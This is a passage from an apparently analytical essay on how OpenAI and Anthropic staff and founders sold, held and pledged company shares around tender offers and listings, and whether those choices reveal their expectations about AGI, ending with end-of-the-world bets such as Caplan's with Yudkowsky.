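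In September Altman ruled out an IPO in 2026, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Garfinkle wondered whether it was easier for Altman to talk about apocalyptic fears than about the company's present problems. In early November Brockman said he expected OpenAI to be ready in 2027, but the company was raising money partly in case the listing slipped again (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

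The delay gives people with very short timelines a particular reason to sell when they can. If OpenAI lists in mid-2027 with a six-month lockup, an employee who passed up the buyback can't sell until about the start of 2028, unless the company holds another tender offer first. Kokotajlo's group expects a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, so an employee who shares that forecast and wants to spend or donate the money beforehand would need to sell in the buyback. An employee who expects AGI in 2060 but wants to buy a house next spring would also need to sell then.

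If OpenAI listed its shares, its directors and senior managers would have to report their trades, and outsiders could see what fraction of their shares each of them sold. Ordinary employees would not have to report their trades.

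## What Anthropic staff and founders kept and sold

Anthropic's staff had far fewer chances to sell than OpenAI's. The company first offered to buy back employee shares in May 2025, at a valuation of $61.5 billion, the same as in its funding round that March. Current and former employees with at least two years' service could each sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million, according to McKay, in *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*.

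Under those limits, eligible staff had to keep most of their shares. Someone with $50 million of shares could sell only 4% of them. The employee in the Merton example, with $2 million in total and 95% of it in company shares, could have sold the full 20% and still had 76% of their wealth in Anthropic. That is more than three times the percentage Merton's rule gives for someone who expects the shares to beat a safe investment by 30% a year.

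Fewer than 300 current staff can have qualified in May 2025, because sellers needed two years' service and Anthropic had about 300 employees at the end of 2023. Even if 300 people had each sold the maximum, the total would have been $600 million, or about 1% of the company.

### The tender at $350 billion

In February 2026 Anthropic was preparing a tender offer at a valuation of at least $350 billion, alongside a funding round that could raise more than $20 billion (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026)). Investors reportedly lined up as much as $6 billion to buy employees' shares, but staff offered less than that for sale. This is consistent with the estimates Wilson cites, which leave less than $5 billion in sales by June 2026 for Anthropic's staff and the early investors in both companies combined.

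Staff and founders who kept their shares did very well. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and listed in November at about $1.5 trillion, counting staff options and other shares it had yet to issue. Shares that an employee sold for $2 million in the 2025 buyback would have been worth somewhat less than $49 million at the listing price, after allowing for the new shares Anthropic had issued.

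Revenue grew even faster than the valuation, so holding through that rise may not show faith in AGI. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about 1,300% more than a year earlier, with growth of 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The quarterly figures in the table are yearly rates, calculated by working out each quarter's revenue from those numbers and multiplying it by four. The 2025 figure is the yearly rate McKay reports.

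| Date | Event | Valuation | Yearly rate of revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Buyback | $61.5 billion | $1.4 billion | 44 |
| February 2026 | Tender offer | $350 billion | $19 billion | 18 |
| May 2026 | Funding round | $965 billion | $46 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | Listing | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |

At the listing, investors paid half as much for each dollar of revenue as they had in 2025. An employee deciding in February 2026 whether to sell shares could have foreseen most of the later gain by guessing that revenue would more than triple by the autumn and that investors would keep paying about 20 times revenue. Sales staff could have guessed both without any opinion about AGI.

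The prospect of a listing gave them another reason to wait. Suppose an employee thought the shares had a 60% chance of doubling by the time Anthropic went public and a 40% chance of halving. For a person with logarithmic utility, the best share of wealth to keep in a bet like this is

p / a − (1 − p) / b,

where p is the chance of winning, a is the fraction lost if the bet fails and b is the fraction gained if it succeeds. Here that gives 0.6 / 0.5 − 0.4 / 1, or 80%. If the chance of doubling was 70%, the result is above 100%, and the employee should have kept everything. Neither calculation includes a date for AGI.

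Revenue and AGI are partly linked, because customers pay more as AI does more of their work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's registration document, Mowshowitz (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan and infers that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, anyone who plans to hold the shares for ten years is betting on AI that improves AI. Staff who waited nine months for a better price were not making that bet, so what staff did once they could sell on the open market would be better evidence of their expectations about AGI.

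### What the founders sold

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, the day before trading began. Existing shareholders sold 23,648,646 of the 980 million shares in the offering (Anthropic, 2026). Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares. Together, the founders' sales exactly equal the existing shareholders' total, so no other employee or investor sold in the offering itself. The banks later bought another 147 million shares, all issued by Anthropic (Anthropic, 2026).

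Each founder received about $280 million. Dario Amodei sold 1.4% of his shares, and the others sold a similar fraction because the seven have nearly equal stakes.

The odd number of shares seems to come from a round dollar amount. On 10 November Anthropic was advertising a price of $70 to $78 a share, and $250 million divided by the $74 midpoint is 3,378,378. The founders apparently agreed to take $250 million each, and heavy demand then added $30 million to each founder's proceeds. Because all seven sold the same amount, their sales reflect one joint decision rather than seven separate opinions about the company, let alone about AGI.

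The founders decided how many shares to sell before trading began, and they sold at the offer price. They were therefore not reacting to the fall in the share price, though Tangermann presented the sales as cashing out during it. They may have worried beforehand that the shares would fall.

After the offering, each founder still had between 237 million and 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at $85 a share, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*. The founders don't need these shares to keep control of the company, which is a common reason for founders to hold on to shares. A company they own together holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no right to profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

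The founders had other reasons to sell so little, none of which depend on when they expect AGI. If they had tried to sell a quarter of their shares in the offering, buyers would have asked what was wrong and offered less. All seven have also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and donors can reasonably take more risk than people who are saving for themselves. Each founder already has $280 million in cash, enough to buy almost anything they might personally want, so they have little need to protect the rest of their wealth.

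The founders can sell up to 29% of their shares after Anthropic publishes its results for the first quarter of 2027, about 180 days after the listing. At early December's price, each founder would get about $8 billion from selling the full 29%. About seven months will then remain in the period in which Amodei forecast that AI would become better than almost all humans at almost everything.

### What staff could sell

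The public could first buy shares on the market at 11:50 on the morning of 19 November, when they opened at $111.50. They closed that day at $97.17 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026)). On 24 November they closed at $81.91, below the offer price. They fell as low as $73.85 that week, then recovered to $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026)). The latest reported close, in early December, is $119.68, after a record high of $123.18 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026)).

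An employee with 100,000 shares therefore held stock worth $11.2 million at the first trade, $7.4 million at the low point within days, and $12 million by early December. Swings that large are a reason to sell some shares, whatever one thinks about AGI. Staff had also just seen shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fall sharply in the six months since its listing, so employees who kept theirs lost much of the value (The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*).

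Anthropic's lockup was looser for staff than for founders. From the first trade, employees, former employees, consultants and non-founder officers and directors could sell 10% of the shares covered by the lockup. Together they could sell up to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At the first day's closing price, those shares were worth about $31 billion, more than four times what OpenAI's staff sold in October 2025.

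| When | Who | How much they may sell |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Staff and other insiders except founders | 10% of their locked-up shares |
| 15 December 2026 to 2 February 2027 | Larger holders | About 1.3 billion shares in four stages |
| After the results for 2026 | Employees | Another 35% |
| After the results for early 2027 | Founders | Up to 29% |

Further releases follow over the next year until people can sell everything.

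Staff could have sold anywhere from zero to 315 million shares on the first day, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many they sold. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, but MarketWatch points out that this volume doesn't show how many came from insiders.

Even the true figure would be hard to interpret if it were high. An employee with 95% of their wealth in Anthropic who sold the full 10% would still have about 86% of it there, so nearly anyone who follows ordinary financial advice would sell as much as the lockup allowed. A low figure would be more informative, because if thousands of employees had turned down a chance to sell a tenth of their shares at a third above the offer price, many of them must have expected the price to go much higher.

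The lockup may also keep some of the people with the shortest timelines from selling. An employee can sell at most 45% of their locked-up shares by the time the second staff release opens in 2027. An employee who expects AGI that summer, and wants to spend or donate the money before then, may still own a large block of shares only because the lockup hasn't ended.

### Why officers report their trades and employees don't

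The founders' sales are public because a company has to name the shareholders who sell in its offering. For later sales, outsiders depend on Section 16(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires a listed company's directors, senior officers and anyone who owns more than 10% of its shares to report their trades on Form 4, normally within two business days. Congress wanted investors to see how the people running a company traded its shares, because they know the most about it and could profit unfairly.

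The duty to report depends on a person's position, not on what they know. A researcher who has seen the results of Anthropic's next model may know more about the company's future than some of its directors. The researcher can't legally trade on secret information, but doesn't have to tell the public about a lawful sale. Novaknown counts eight officers and directors who must report, at a company with about 5,300 employees.

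One of the eight is the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao. On 27 November Rao used options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.30 each and sold them the same day for about $90 to $92 each, or roughly $75 million in total. Rao still directly owned about 2 million shares and 11.1 million options afterwards (Rao 2026, *SEC Form 4*), so the sale was about 6% of the shares and options Rao had directly owned before it.

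Few people can have known Anthropic's finances better than Rao, yet within a week the same shares would have sold for about $99 million. Rao evidently either didn't foresee the rise or had more important reasons to sell. One sale proves little, but this one fits Lakonishok and Lee's finding that managers' sales generally don't predict poor returns.

Purchases are usually more informative, and one director, Chris Liddell, bought 60,240 shares at the offer price of $83, for $5 million. But his purchase is weak evidence of what he believes about AGI, because even someone who doubted everything Amodei says about it would have had good reason to buy. Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available, and on the morning of the listing, futures prices pointed to a gain of about 25%.

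The company's annual report may provide better evidence about ordinary staff, because it should give the total number of options that employees exercised during 2026. Huddart and Lang found that a company's overall exercise rate predicted its share price. The total would not show exactly how much employees sold, though, because some exercise options and keep the shares.

### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

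In October 2025, OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of shares. A few months later, Anthropic's staff offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy. The sales differed in ways that could explain this contrast, so it doesn't necessarily show that Anthropic's employees believed more strongly in AGI or in their company.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the company | Nearly 10 years | About 5 years |
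| Employees about two years earlier | Roughly 770 | About 300 |
| Recent rise in valuation | From $157 billion to $500 billion in about a year | From $61.5 billion to $350 billion in nine months |
| Stock market listing | Still to come in December 2026 | About nine months later |

Anthropic's tender could have run short of sellers even if its staff were just as willing to sell as OpenAI's, mainly because fewer employees may have been eligible. OpenAI required two years' service or ownership, and Anthropic had set a two-year rule for its buyback. If Anthropic kept that rule for the tender, only about 300 current employees and some former ones could take part. OpenAI's sellers received about $11 million each on average. If 300 people at Anthropic had sold as much per person, the total would have been $3.3 billion, less than the $6 billion investors had to spend.

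The two shortfalls also measure different things. OpenAI staff sold 64% of the maximum the company allowed. Anthropic staff offered less than investors wanted to buy, and the size of that gap depends on how much money the investors had raised as well as on what staff thought. Comparing willingness to sell would require knowing what fraction of their eligible shares staff sold at each company.

Anthropic's staff had good reasons to wait before selling. The company had grown almost sixfold in valuation in nine months and filed confidentially for a listing during 2026, so they could expect to sell on the open market before long. OpenAI's staff had no such date to wait for. But OpenAI had held several earlier share sales, so some long-serving employees had already paid for their houses, while many at Anthropic had never been able to sell more than $2 million worth. That should have made Anthropic's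 staff keener to sell, which makes their restraint somewhat more impressive.

Caps on sales also complicate the comparison. About 75 people reached OpenAI's $30 million limit, selling about $2.25 billion in total. Under the $2 million cap in Anthropic's 2025 buyback, the same people could have sold only about $150 million. The difference between those totals comes from the companies' rules.

The difference in behaviour is still slight evidence that Anthropic's staff were more confident in their shares, and much weaker evidence that they expected AGI sooner. A comparison after OpenAI goes public would be fairer if both companies published how much their staff sold in the first year after listing, but neither has to.

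### xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Musk's AI company, xAI, merged with SpaceX before SpaceX listed in June 2026, so its staff now have shares in a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. No existing shareholder sold in SpaceX's offering, and the first lockup ended in August (The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*). SpaceX's share price fell below its offer price after 21 trading days, before that lockup ended, so xAI engineers could not sell during the fall. Another 12.9 billion shares are due to become available by mid-2027.

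Nobody appears to have reported how much xAI's staff have sold since August. The figure would be hard to connect to AGI anyway, because an engineer who expects xAI to build AGI in 2028 might still sell if the rocket business looks overpriced, and one who thinks AGI is far away might keep the shares for the satellite business.

The position is simpler for staff at Google DeepMind and Meta, whose employers' shares have traded publicly for years. They receive much of their pay as restricted stock units, and can usually sell the shares soon after they vest, except when company rules forbid trading. American employees owe income tax on the full value of the shares at vesting, whether or not they sell. Keeping $100,000 of newly vested shares is therefore the same as receiving $100,000 in cash and buying the company's stock with it, apart from small trading costs.

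That makes their choices clearer evidence than those of Anthropic's or OpenAI's staff, who have had to wait for tender offers and lockups. Someone at DeepMind who keeps every share for years is making the same bet again at each vesting date, unless they just never got round to selling. But ordinary employees at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and at Meta don't have to report their trades either, and there seem to be no published figures on what their AI researchers do with their shares.

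The bet is also less closely tied to AGI. Both companies earn most of their money from advertising, so their shares could do well for decades without AGI. Alphabet owns about 14% of Anthropic, so a DeepMind researcher who expects Anthropic to build AGI first, and soon, could keep their Alphabet shares and still gain a little if they are right.

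## Giving shares away

Anthropic's founders kept nearly all their shares at the listing, but they have pledged 80% to charity. That is about 1.35 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. People who expected money to become useless might well make such a pledge, but so might very rich people who had always meant to give.

### Promises and completed gifts

Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the founders' pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders haven't decided when they will give or who will receive the money. It could go to charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds, according to Sataua's *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026).

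A gift to a donor-advised fund is irrevocable. The donor hands shares to a charity that runs the account, takes the tax deduction that year and can recommend grants to other charities at any later time. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that Dario Amodei had put 4.6 million shares into such funds by the end of September 2026. He still votes those shares but no longer owns them. They were worth about $380 million at the offer price and outnumber the shares he later sold in the offering, but they are little more than 2% of what he has promised to give. The other founders may also have made gifts that don't appear in the filing's ownership table, which covers only shares that a person owns or votes.

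About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a donation programme in which the company adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving staff, and one for each given by newer staff. Anthropic's early job advertisements offered the three-for-one match on up to half of an employee's equity grant. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that staff have pledged about $23 billion in shares at a price of $95, which the company would match with about $53 billion. If both figures are right, about $15 billion of the pledges get the higher match and $8 billion the lower one, so most of the pledged money comes from people who joined early.

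If half of 5,300 employees take part, the average pledge is nearly $9 million. That sounds enormous, but it amounts to about 242 million shares, or roughly 8% of the options and share awards that employees held at the listing. It is a smaller fraction of everything they own, because many also hold shares outright. The estimate doesn't separate shares that staff have already handed over from shares they have only promised. It also leaves out the founders' pledge. (Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds another 5% of the company, is not anybody's personal money.)

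### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's donation rounds

Sam Altman signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, when he was 39. Its signatories publicly promise to give away at least half their wealth, during their lives or in their wills. Nobody can enforce the promise, and Altman could keep it through his will even if he died at 90, so it is compatible with any AGI timeline. He owned no shares in OpenAI, so the pledge concerns his other wealth. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* mentions that founders of OpenAI have also pledged large amounts of company stock once the company goes public, but it doesn't give names or amounts.

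| Step | Can the donor back out? | When does a working charity get the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | Yes | No date |
| Giving Pledge | Yes | By the donor's death or through their will |
| Gift to a donor-advised fund | No | When the donor recommends a grant, with no deadline |
| Gift straight to a charity | No | At once |

OpenAI's staff could not always donate their shares when they wanted to. The company ran donation rounds in 2021 and 2022, according to Storyboard18 (2025), and then told staff that another would follow a share sale to SoftBank. That round opened in November 2025, about 18 months after the promise, and gave employees little time to decide. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* describes the frustration the delay caused. OpenAI said it limited donations because it needed to manage who owned its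 shares, given its unusual structure, according to AllMind's *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity*.

An employee who expected AGI by 2027 and wanted to fund safety research in 2024 had to wait a year and a half, out of the three years they thought they had. OpenAI's valuation rose during the wait, so each share they gave was worth several times as much. Neither the delay nor the larger gift is evidence of when the employee expected AGI.

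### Amodei's reasons

Dario Amodei made the case for giving in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He expects AI to displace workers faster than they can find new jobs, and argues that "wealthy individuals have an obligation to help solve this problem". He finds it sad that many rich people in technology now see philanthropy as fraudulent or useless, and notes that the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American government's AIDS programme, have saved tens of millions of lives.

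Amodei also worries about power, and fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". His reason is that elected governments listen to ordinary people partly because the economy needs their work. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, or about $600 billion today, and Elon Musk had already passed that figure. Amodei thinks AI companies could one day be worth $30 trillion and create personal fortunes well into the trillions. He considers private giving too small for the problem and wants higher taxes as well.

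These reasons imply that Amodei expects money to keep mattering, because if it stopped, nobody would have to worry about who owned it. His argument assumes a future in which wages disappear and the wealthy keep their wealth, and in that future his shares would be worth more to him than ever. So his pledge, if he keeps it, is a larger sacrifice on his own view of AGI than on Musk's.

He also wrote that the rich should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", but the founders' pledge covers only their wealth. Sataua points out that each founder keeps their say over the founders' special voting share as long as they hold on to 2% of their ordinary voting shares. They could give away 98% of those shares and still help control the company, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board.

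Amodei called giving, taxes and his other proposals "ways to buy time" before AI can do everything. In the same essay, he suspected that AI capable of most or all jobs would arrive in "much less than 5 years", or well before 2031, so money meant to buy time would have to be spent before then.

### What short timelines predict

Someone who expects a dollar to be nearly useless to them after AGI gives up little by donating it. For founders, though, this hardly matters, because they give up little anyway. One with $20 billion who gives away 80% keeps $4 billion. If usefulness falls with the square of spending, as for the more cautious person in the pension examples, that gift hurts the founder one forty-thousandth as much as the same percentage would hurt someone with $500,000. (With logarithmic utility it would hurt them equally, which is hard to believe of anyone who has $4 billion left.)

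Beliefs about life after AGI matter more to an engineer with $3 million who is deciding whether to give away half. Engineers who expect abundance can give more freely than those who fear falling into a permanent underclass and want to keep every share. Amodei writes in his essay that companies may be able to keep paying employees long after AI has taken over their work, and that Anthropic is considering how to do so. Employees who believe this can afford to give more, however soon they expect AGI.

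Timelines have a more direct effect on when to give. Donors who want to influence how AGI turns out have to give before it arrives, but if their shares are about to soar, waiting gives them more to donate. The saving rule from the first section works here too, with p as the chance of AGI within three years. If a share donated today does 1 unit of good, and one donated in three years' time does a if AGI has come and b if it hasn't, waiting is better when

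p × a + (1 − p) × b > 1.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the share gains 50% without AGI and a dollar does as much good as before, so b is 1.5. With AGI, the share rises twentyfold. If the decisions that matter have already been made by then, a dollar might do only 2% as much good, so a is 0.4. If there is still plenty to fund, or if cheap AI labour lets charities do much more with each dollar, the figure might be 10%, so a is 2.

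| Chance of AGI within three years | A dollar does 2% as much good after AGI | A dollar does 10% as much good after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84: give now | 1.80: wait |
| 20% | 1.28: wait | 1.60: wait |

Donors should give now only if they think AGI is likely to come soon and that money given after it arrives will be too late. Donors who wait could expect AGI either soon or much later. So giving quickly is some evidence that a donor expects AGI soon, but waiting is much weaker evidence that a donor expects it later.

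### Whether to give now or later

Much of the public argument about when to give has come from people connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a donation does the most good. In December 2025, Kaufman argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that donors should give early, for a reason that doesn't depend on AGI. He expected Anthropic's staff to donate billions to the causes he cares about, which would leave those causes short of capable people rather than money, so his own donations would do more good before the billions arrived. In his example, other donors give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would make up 9% of its funding this year but only 1% next year.

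Kaufman was writing as an ordinary donor with savings, whereas an Anthropic employee's shares might grow while they wait. If a charity does good in proportion to the percentage increase in its funding, the shares would have to rise about ninefold in a year to make up for the influx of other donors' money in Kaufman's example. Anthropic's valuation rose about fourfold between the February 2026 tender and the listing, so giving early would have been better if that money had arrived on time. But most of the staff's shares are still under lockup, so a donor who waited has lost less than the example suggests.

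Charities expect large sums. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* puts the figure from the same analysis at around $50 billion, or about 8% of all American giving, and urges people to start projects that could use the money. Some charities are already preparing. GiveDirectly needs the people it helps to have mobile phones, so it has built up a supply chain for many more phones. Alexander Berger, who runs the large funder Coefficient Giving, said in July that it wanted "to spend faster".

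People who work with donors also see reasons to go slowly. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". David Callahan, who edits a news site on philanthropy, said the very rich tend to give modestly at first because they are busy and need time to decide (Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). According to *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, most Anthropic employees would rather find a fund manager they trust than pick charities themselves, and finding one also takes time.

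Transformer adds a reason to wait that does involve AGI. Many of the company's staff seemed to think its valuation in early 2026 was too low, and anyone who believes that has reason to keep the shares, whether they plan to buy a house or give the money to charity. But the shares could lose their value before a charity receives anything. Some effective altruist groups had counted on grants from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and they are now wary of relying on any single source of wealth. A donor-advised fund partly addresses both worries. It normally pays no tax when it sells donated shares, so a donor can protect the gift from a crash in the share price and still decide later where to send it.

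### How fast the money is moving

Most Anthropic employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders' lockup can last until November 2027. People who share the forecast of Kokotajlo's group may be unable to give much until after the months they expect to matter most. Slow giving in 2026 and 2027 is therefore weak evidence of when staff expect AGI.

But the lockup doesn't explain the years before it. Amodei was able to put shares into donor-advised funds before the listing, and he put in about 2% of his. In early 2026, when the company was valued at $380 billion, Transformer valued the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. By the listing, that value had roughly tripled. A founder who gave everything in February would have given charities about a third as much, but nine months earlier. Holding on is consistent with believing that the shares would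 rise sharply, but not with believing that gifts in early 2026 were worth several times as much as gifts in 2027.

The founders' choices will be more telling once they are free to give. If one of them put all their pledged shares into a private foundation in November 2027, American law would require the foundation to pay out about 5% of its assets a year. At that rate, ignoring growth, it would have paid out about 14% of the money by the end of 2030. Amodei forecasts that AI able to do most jobs will exist by then. A donor-advised fund has no annual minimum, so it could have paid out nothing by the same date.

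Some lab staff are already giving money away. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* quotes Justin Steele, who advises donors. He wrote that people inside frontier labs had begun sending him large gifts for global health, and that he was helping to place at least $10 million over several years. Spreading gifts over several years would be odd for a donor who was certain that AGI would arrive in two, but sensible for one who put the chance at 60%. By early 2026, Anthropic's employees had also donated $401,250 to four politicians whom Transformer describes as supporters of AI safety, including Alex Bores. These gifts fit short timelines because they could influence the law within a year or two, but they are tiny, partly because the law limits what one person can give a candidate.

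The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that at least one Anthropic founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children. The accounts invest in American shares, and children generally can't touch the money until the year they turn 18, which is 2044 for a baby born in 2026. The long wait makes the accounts resemble a pension, but a donor who expects AGI by 2030 could still have reason to give to them. By Trammell and Patel's argument, if wages are about to disappear, a share of the capital is the kindest thing to give a child. The donation could also be a way to please a White House that has attacked the company.

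### Taxes, matching and older habits

Tax breaks lower the cost of giving shares away. According to UCLA Law, donors can deduct the full market value of shares they give to charity and also avoid tax on the gain. An employee who pays 35% tax on salary and 23.8% on gains, and who owns $100 of shares that cost almost nothing, would keep $76.20 after selling them. Giving them to charity instead would save $35 in income tax, so the $100 gift would cost the employee $41.20. The charity would receive $200 with Anthropic's one-for-one match and $400 with the three-for-one match, which is nearly $10 for each dollar the gift costs the employee.

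Few people who care about any cause would turn down those terms. As with pensions, gifts beyond the matched amount would be better evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published how many employees make them. Unlike a pension match, the donation match is worthless to an employee who doesn't want to give. About half of staff take part, so many of them do seem to be charitable.

Tax can also speed up a gift. American donors can generally deduct gifts of shares worth up to 30% of their income in a year, so a large sale gives them a reason to donate before 31 December. OpenAI opened its donation round a month after the October 2025 share sale. Someone who made $30 million in that sale could deduct up to about $9 million of donated stock that year. The Currency reported that some of the people who reached the cap gave away their leftover shares, and the deduction may well be why. Anthropic's founders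 made their own large sale in November 2026, so tax would also explain any burst of giving from them this December.

Many of these people were also giving long before they had shares in an AI company. In 2010, eleven years before he co-founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell, which recommends charities, about his own donations (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). His co-founder Jared Kaplan recalled that the two had talked as doctoral students about how to find the charities that do the most good. Transformer reports that Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and the Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell have all signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of their income. This pledge isn't legally binding either. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell.

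Effective altruists are unusually likely both to give money away and to worry that powerful AI is near. A generous pledge from a stranger might therefore be evidence that the person expects powerful AI soon, because it suggests a link to the movement. If the link is already known, the pledge adds almost no further evidence.

A promise also improves a donor's reputation as soon as they make it, even if they never keep it. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he expects AI donors to move faster than earlier ones because they feel both great danger and great promise. Adam Nash expects the same, but he runs Daffy, a company that manages donor-advised funds for Anthropic's staff, so he gains if they give quickly. Philanthropic ties can also hurt a donor's reputation. Olson notes that the White House has used the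 founders' ties to effective altruism against them.

### Size and speed

The size of a pledge is poor evidence about when founders expect AGI. Its dollar value mostly reflects the share price. Between the low point in late November and early December, the founders' pledge rose from about $100 billion to about $162 billion, though none of them pledged more shares. The percentage pledged is better evidence, but a founder who gives away 80% can still live in luxury on the rest, and several of them already had charitable commitments. If 60% of founders like these would make such a pledge when they expect AGI soon, and 50% would when they don't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2.

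How quickly staff give is better evidence of when they expect AGI, if a donation counts only once the money reaches people who spend it. A forecasting question listed by Mantic (2026) applies this standard to the total that Anthropic's founders and staff, together with the company's match, will have donated by the end of 2030. It excludes promises and transfers to foundations and donor-advised funds.

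Suppose 30% of donors with short timelines would pay out most of their pledge within a year of being free to, compared with 10% of other donors. A fast payout would then be three times as likely from a donor with short timelines. If tax deadlines and Kaufman's argument about crowding led 20% of other donors to pay out that fast, instead of 10%, it would be only 1.5 times as likely. These percentages are guesses, but they suggest that even if donors rushed to give, we would need to look at what they funded. Several hundred million dollars for safety research that has to finish by 2029 would be much stronger evidence of short timelines than the same sum for a university endowment.

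The comparison will be unusually direct for Amodei, because he has published both a forecast and a reason for giving that depends on it. His lockup ends by November 2027. If he still held most of his pledged shares at the end of 2028, or had only moved them into a fund, it would be hard to believe both that he expected AI to do nearly all work within two years and that he meant his money to buy time before it did.

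## Wagers, investments and earlier cases of people who expected the end

Most of what lab staff do with their shares and donations would make sense under almost any view of AGI. It is easier to tell believers from doubters by choices that cost a lot if the belief is wrong, such as taking out a loan they expect never to repay or giving up most of their family's wealth.

### Betting on the end of the world

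Nobody can collect on a bet after the world ends, so the sceptic has to pay first. The believer can spend the money while it is still useful, and repays a larger sum if the world is still normal on a set date.

The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could kill everyone. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

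Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation (2^(1/13) − 1). Caplan saw the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates would stay below that level. He thought they almost certainly would, though he considered higher rates far more likely than doomsday. Yudkowsky said he also hoped to use Caplan's record of never having lost a public bet to keep the world from ending.

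In 2026 Caplan made a second such bet, this time with Greg Colbourn, who also expects AI to cause human extinction. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Caplan paid Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. Because Colbourn has less than four years to repay double, the implied interest rate is at least 19% a year. Nobody else had tried to make this bet with Caplan in the nine years since the first one.

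Neither Yudkowsky nor Colbourn works at an AI lab, and no lab employee appears to have made such a bet. One reason is that people with savings can get the same result more cheaply. Suppose an employee wants an extra $250 to spend before 2030. If they sell $250 of an index fund that would have grown by 5% a year, they will be about $300 poorer in 2030. If they take Colbourn's bet, they will owe $500. If the world ends before then, they will have spent the same $250 either way, so selling the fund is better however sure they are of doom.

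An ordinary loan also wouldn't have to be repaid if the world ended, so a believer who can borrow at 6% has no reason to accept 19%. But Colbourn, discussing an earlier €10,000 bet about whether AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027, said he could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% a year, and that the rate might rise above 15%.

Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. But whether borrowing makes sense depends on how likely they think doom is. Suppose a person has logarithmic utility and no savings, earns the same amount in the next four years as in the four after that, and can borrow at 6% a year. If they see a 60% chance that everyone dies between the two periods, they should borrow about 28% of their first-period income. At 10%,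 they shouldn't borrow at all. Most worried lab staff have given figures closer to Hubinger's "above 10%" than to certainty, or have given none, so their lack of debt is weak evidence that they don't take their own view seriously.

Sceptics also have to worry about getting their money back. A reader who commented on the original post at Econlib (2017) thought the bet's value depended mostly on whether both men, or their heirs, would remember to settle it. The risk is greater when the believer is more sincere, because someone who is certain the world will end in 2029 should have nothing left by 2030. The believer could set aside collateral, but locking up $500 to receive $250 leaves them with less to spend than before. These problems help keep the stakes small, and a $250 stake is weak evidence of what someone who earns several hundred thousand dollars a year believes.

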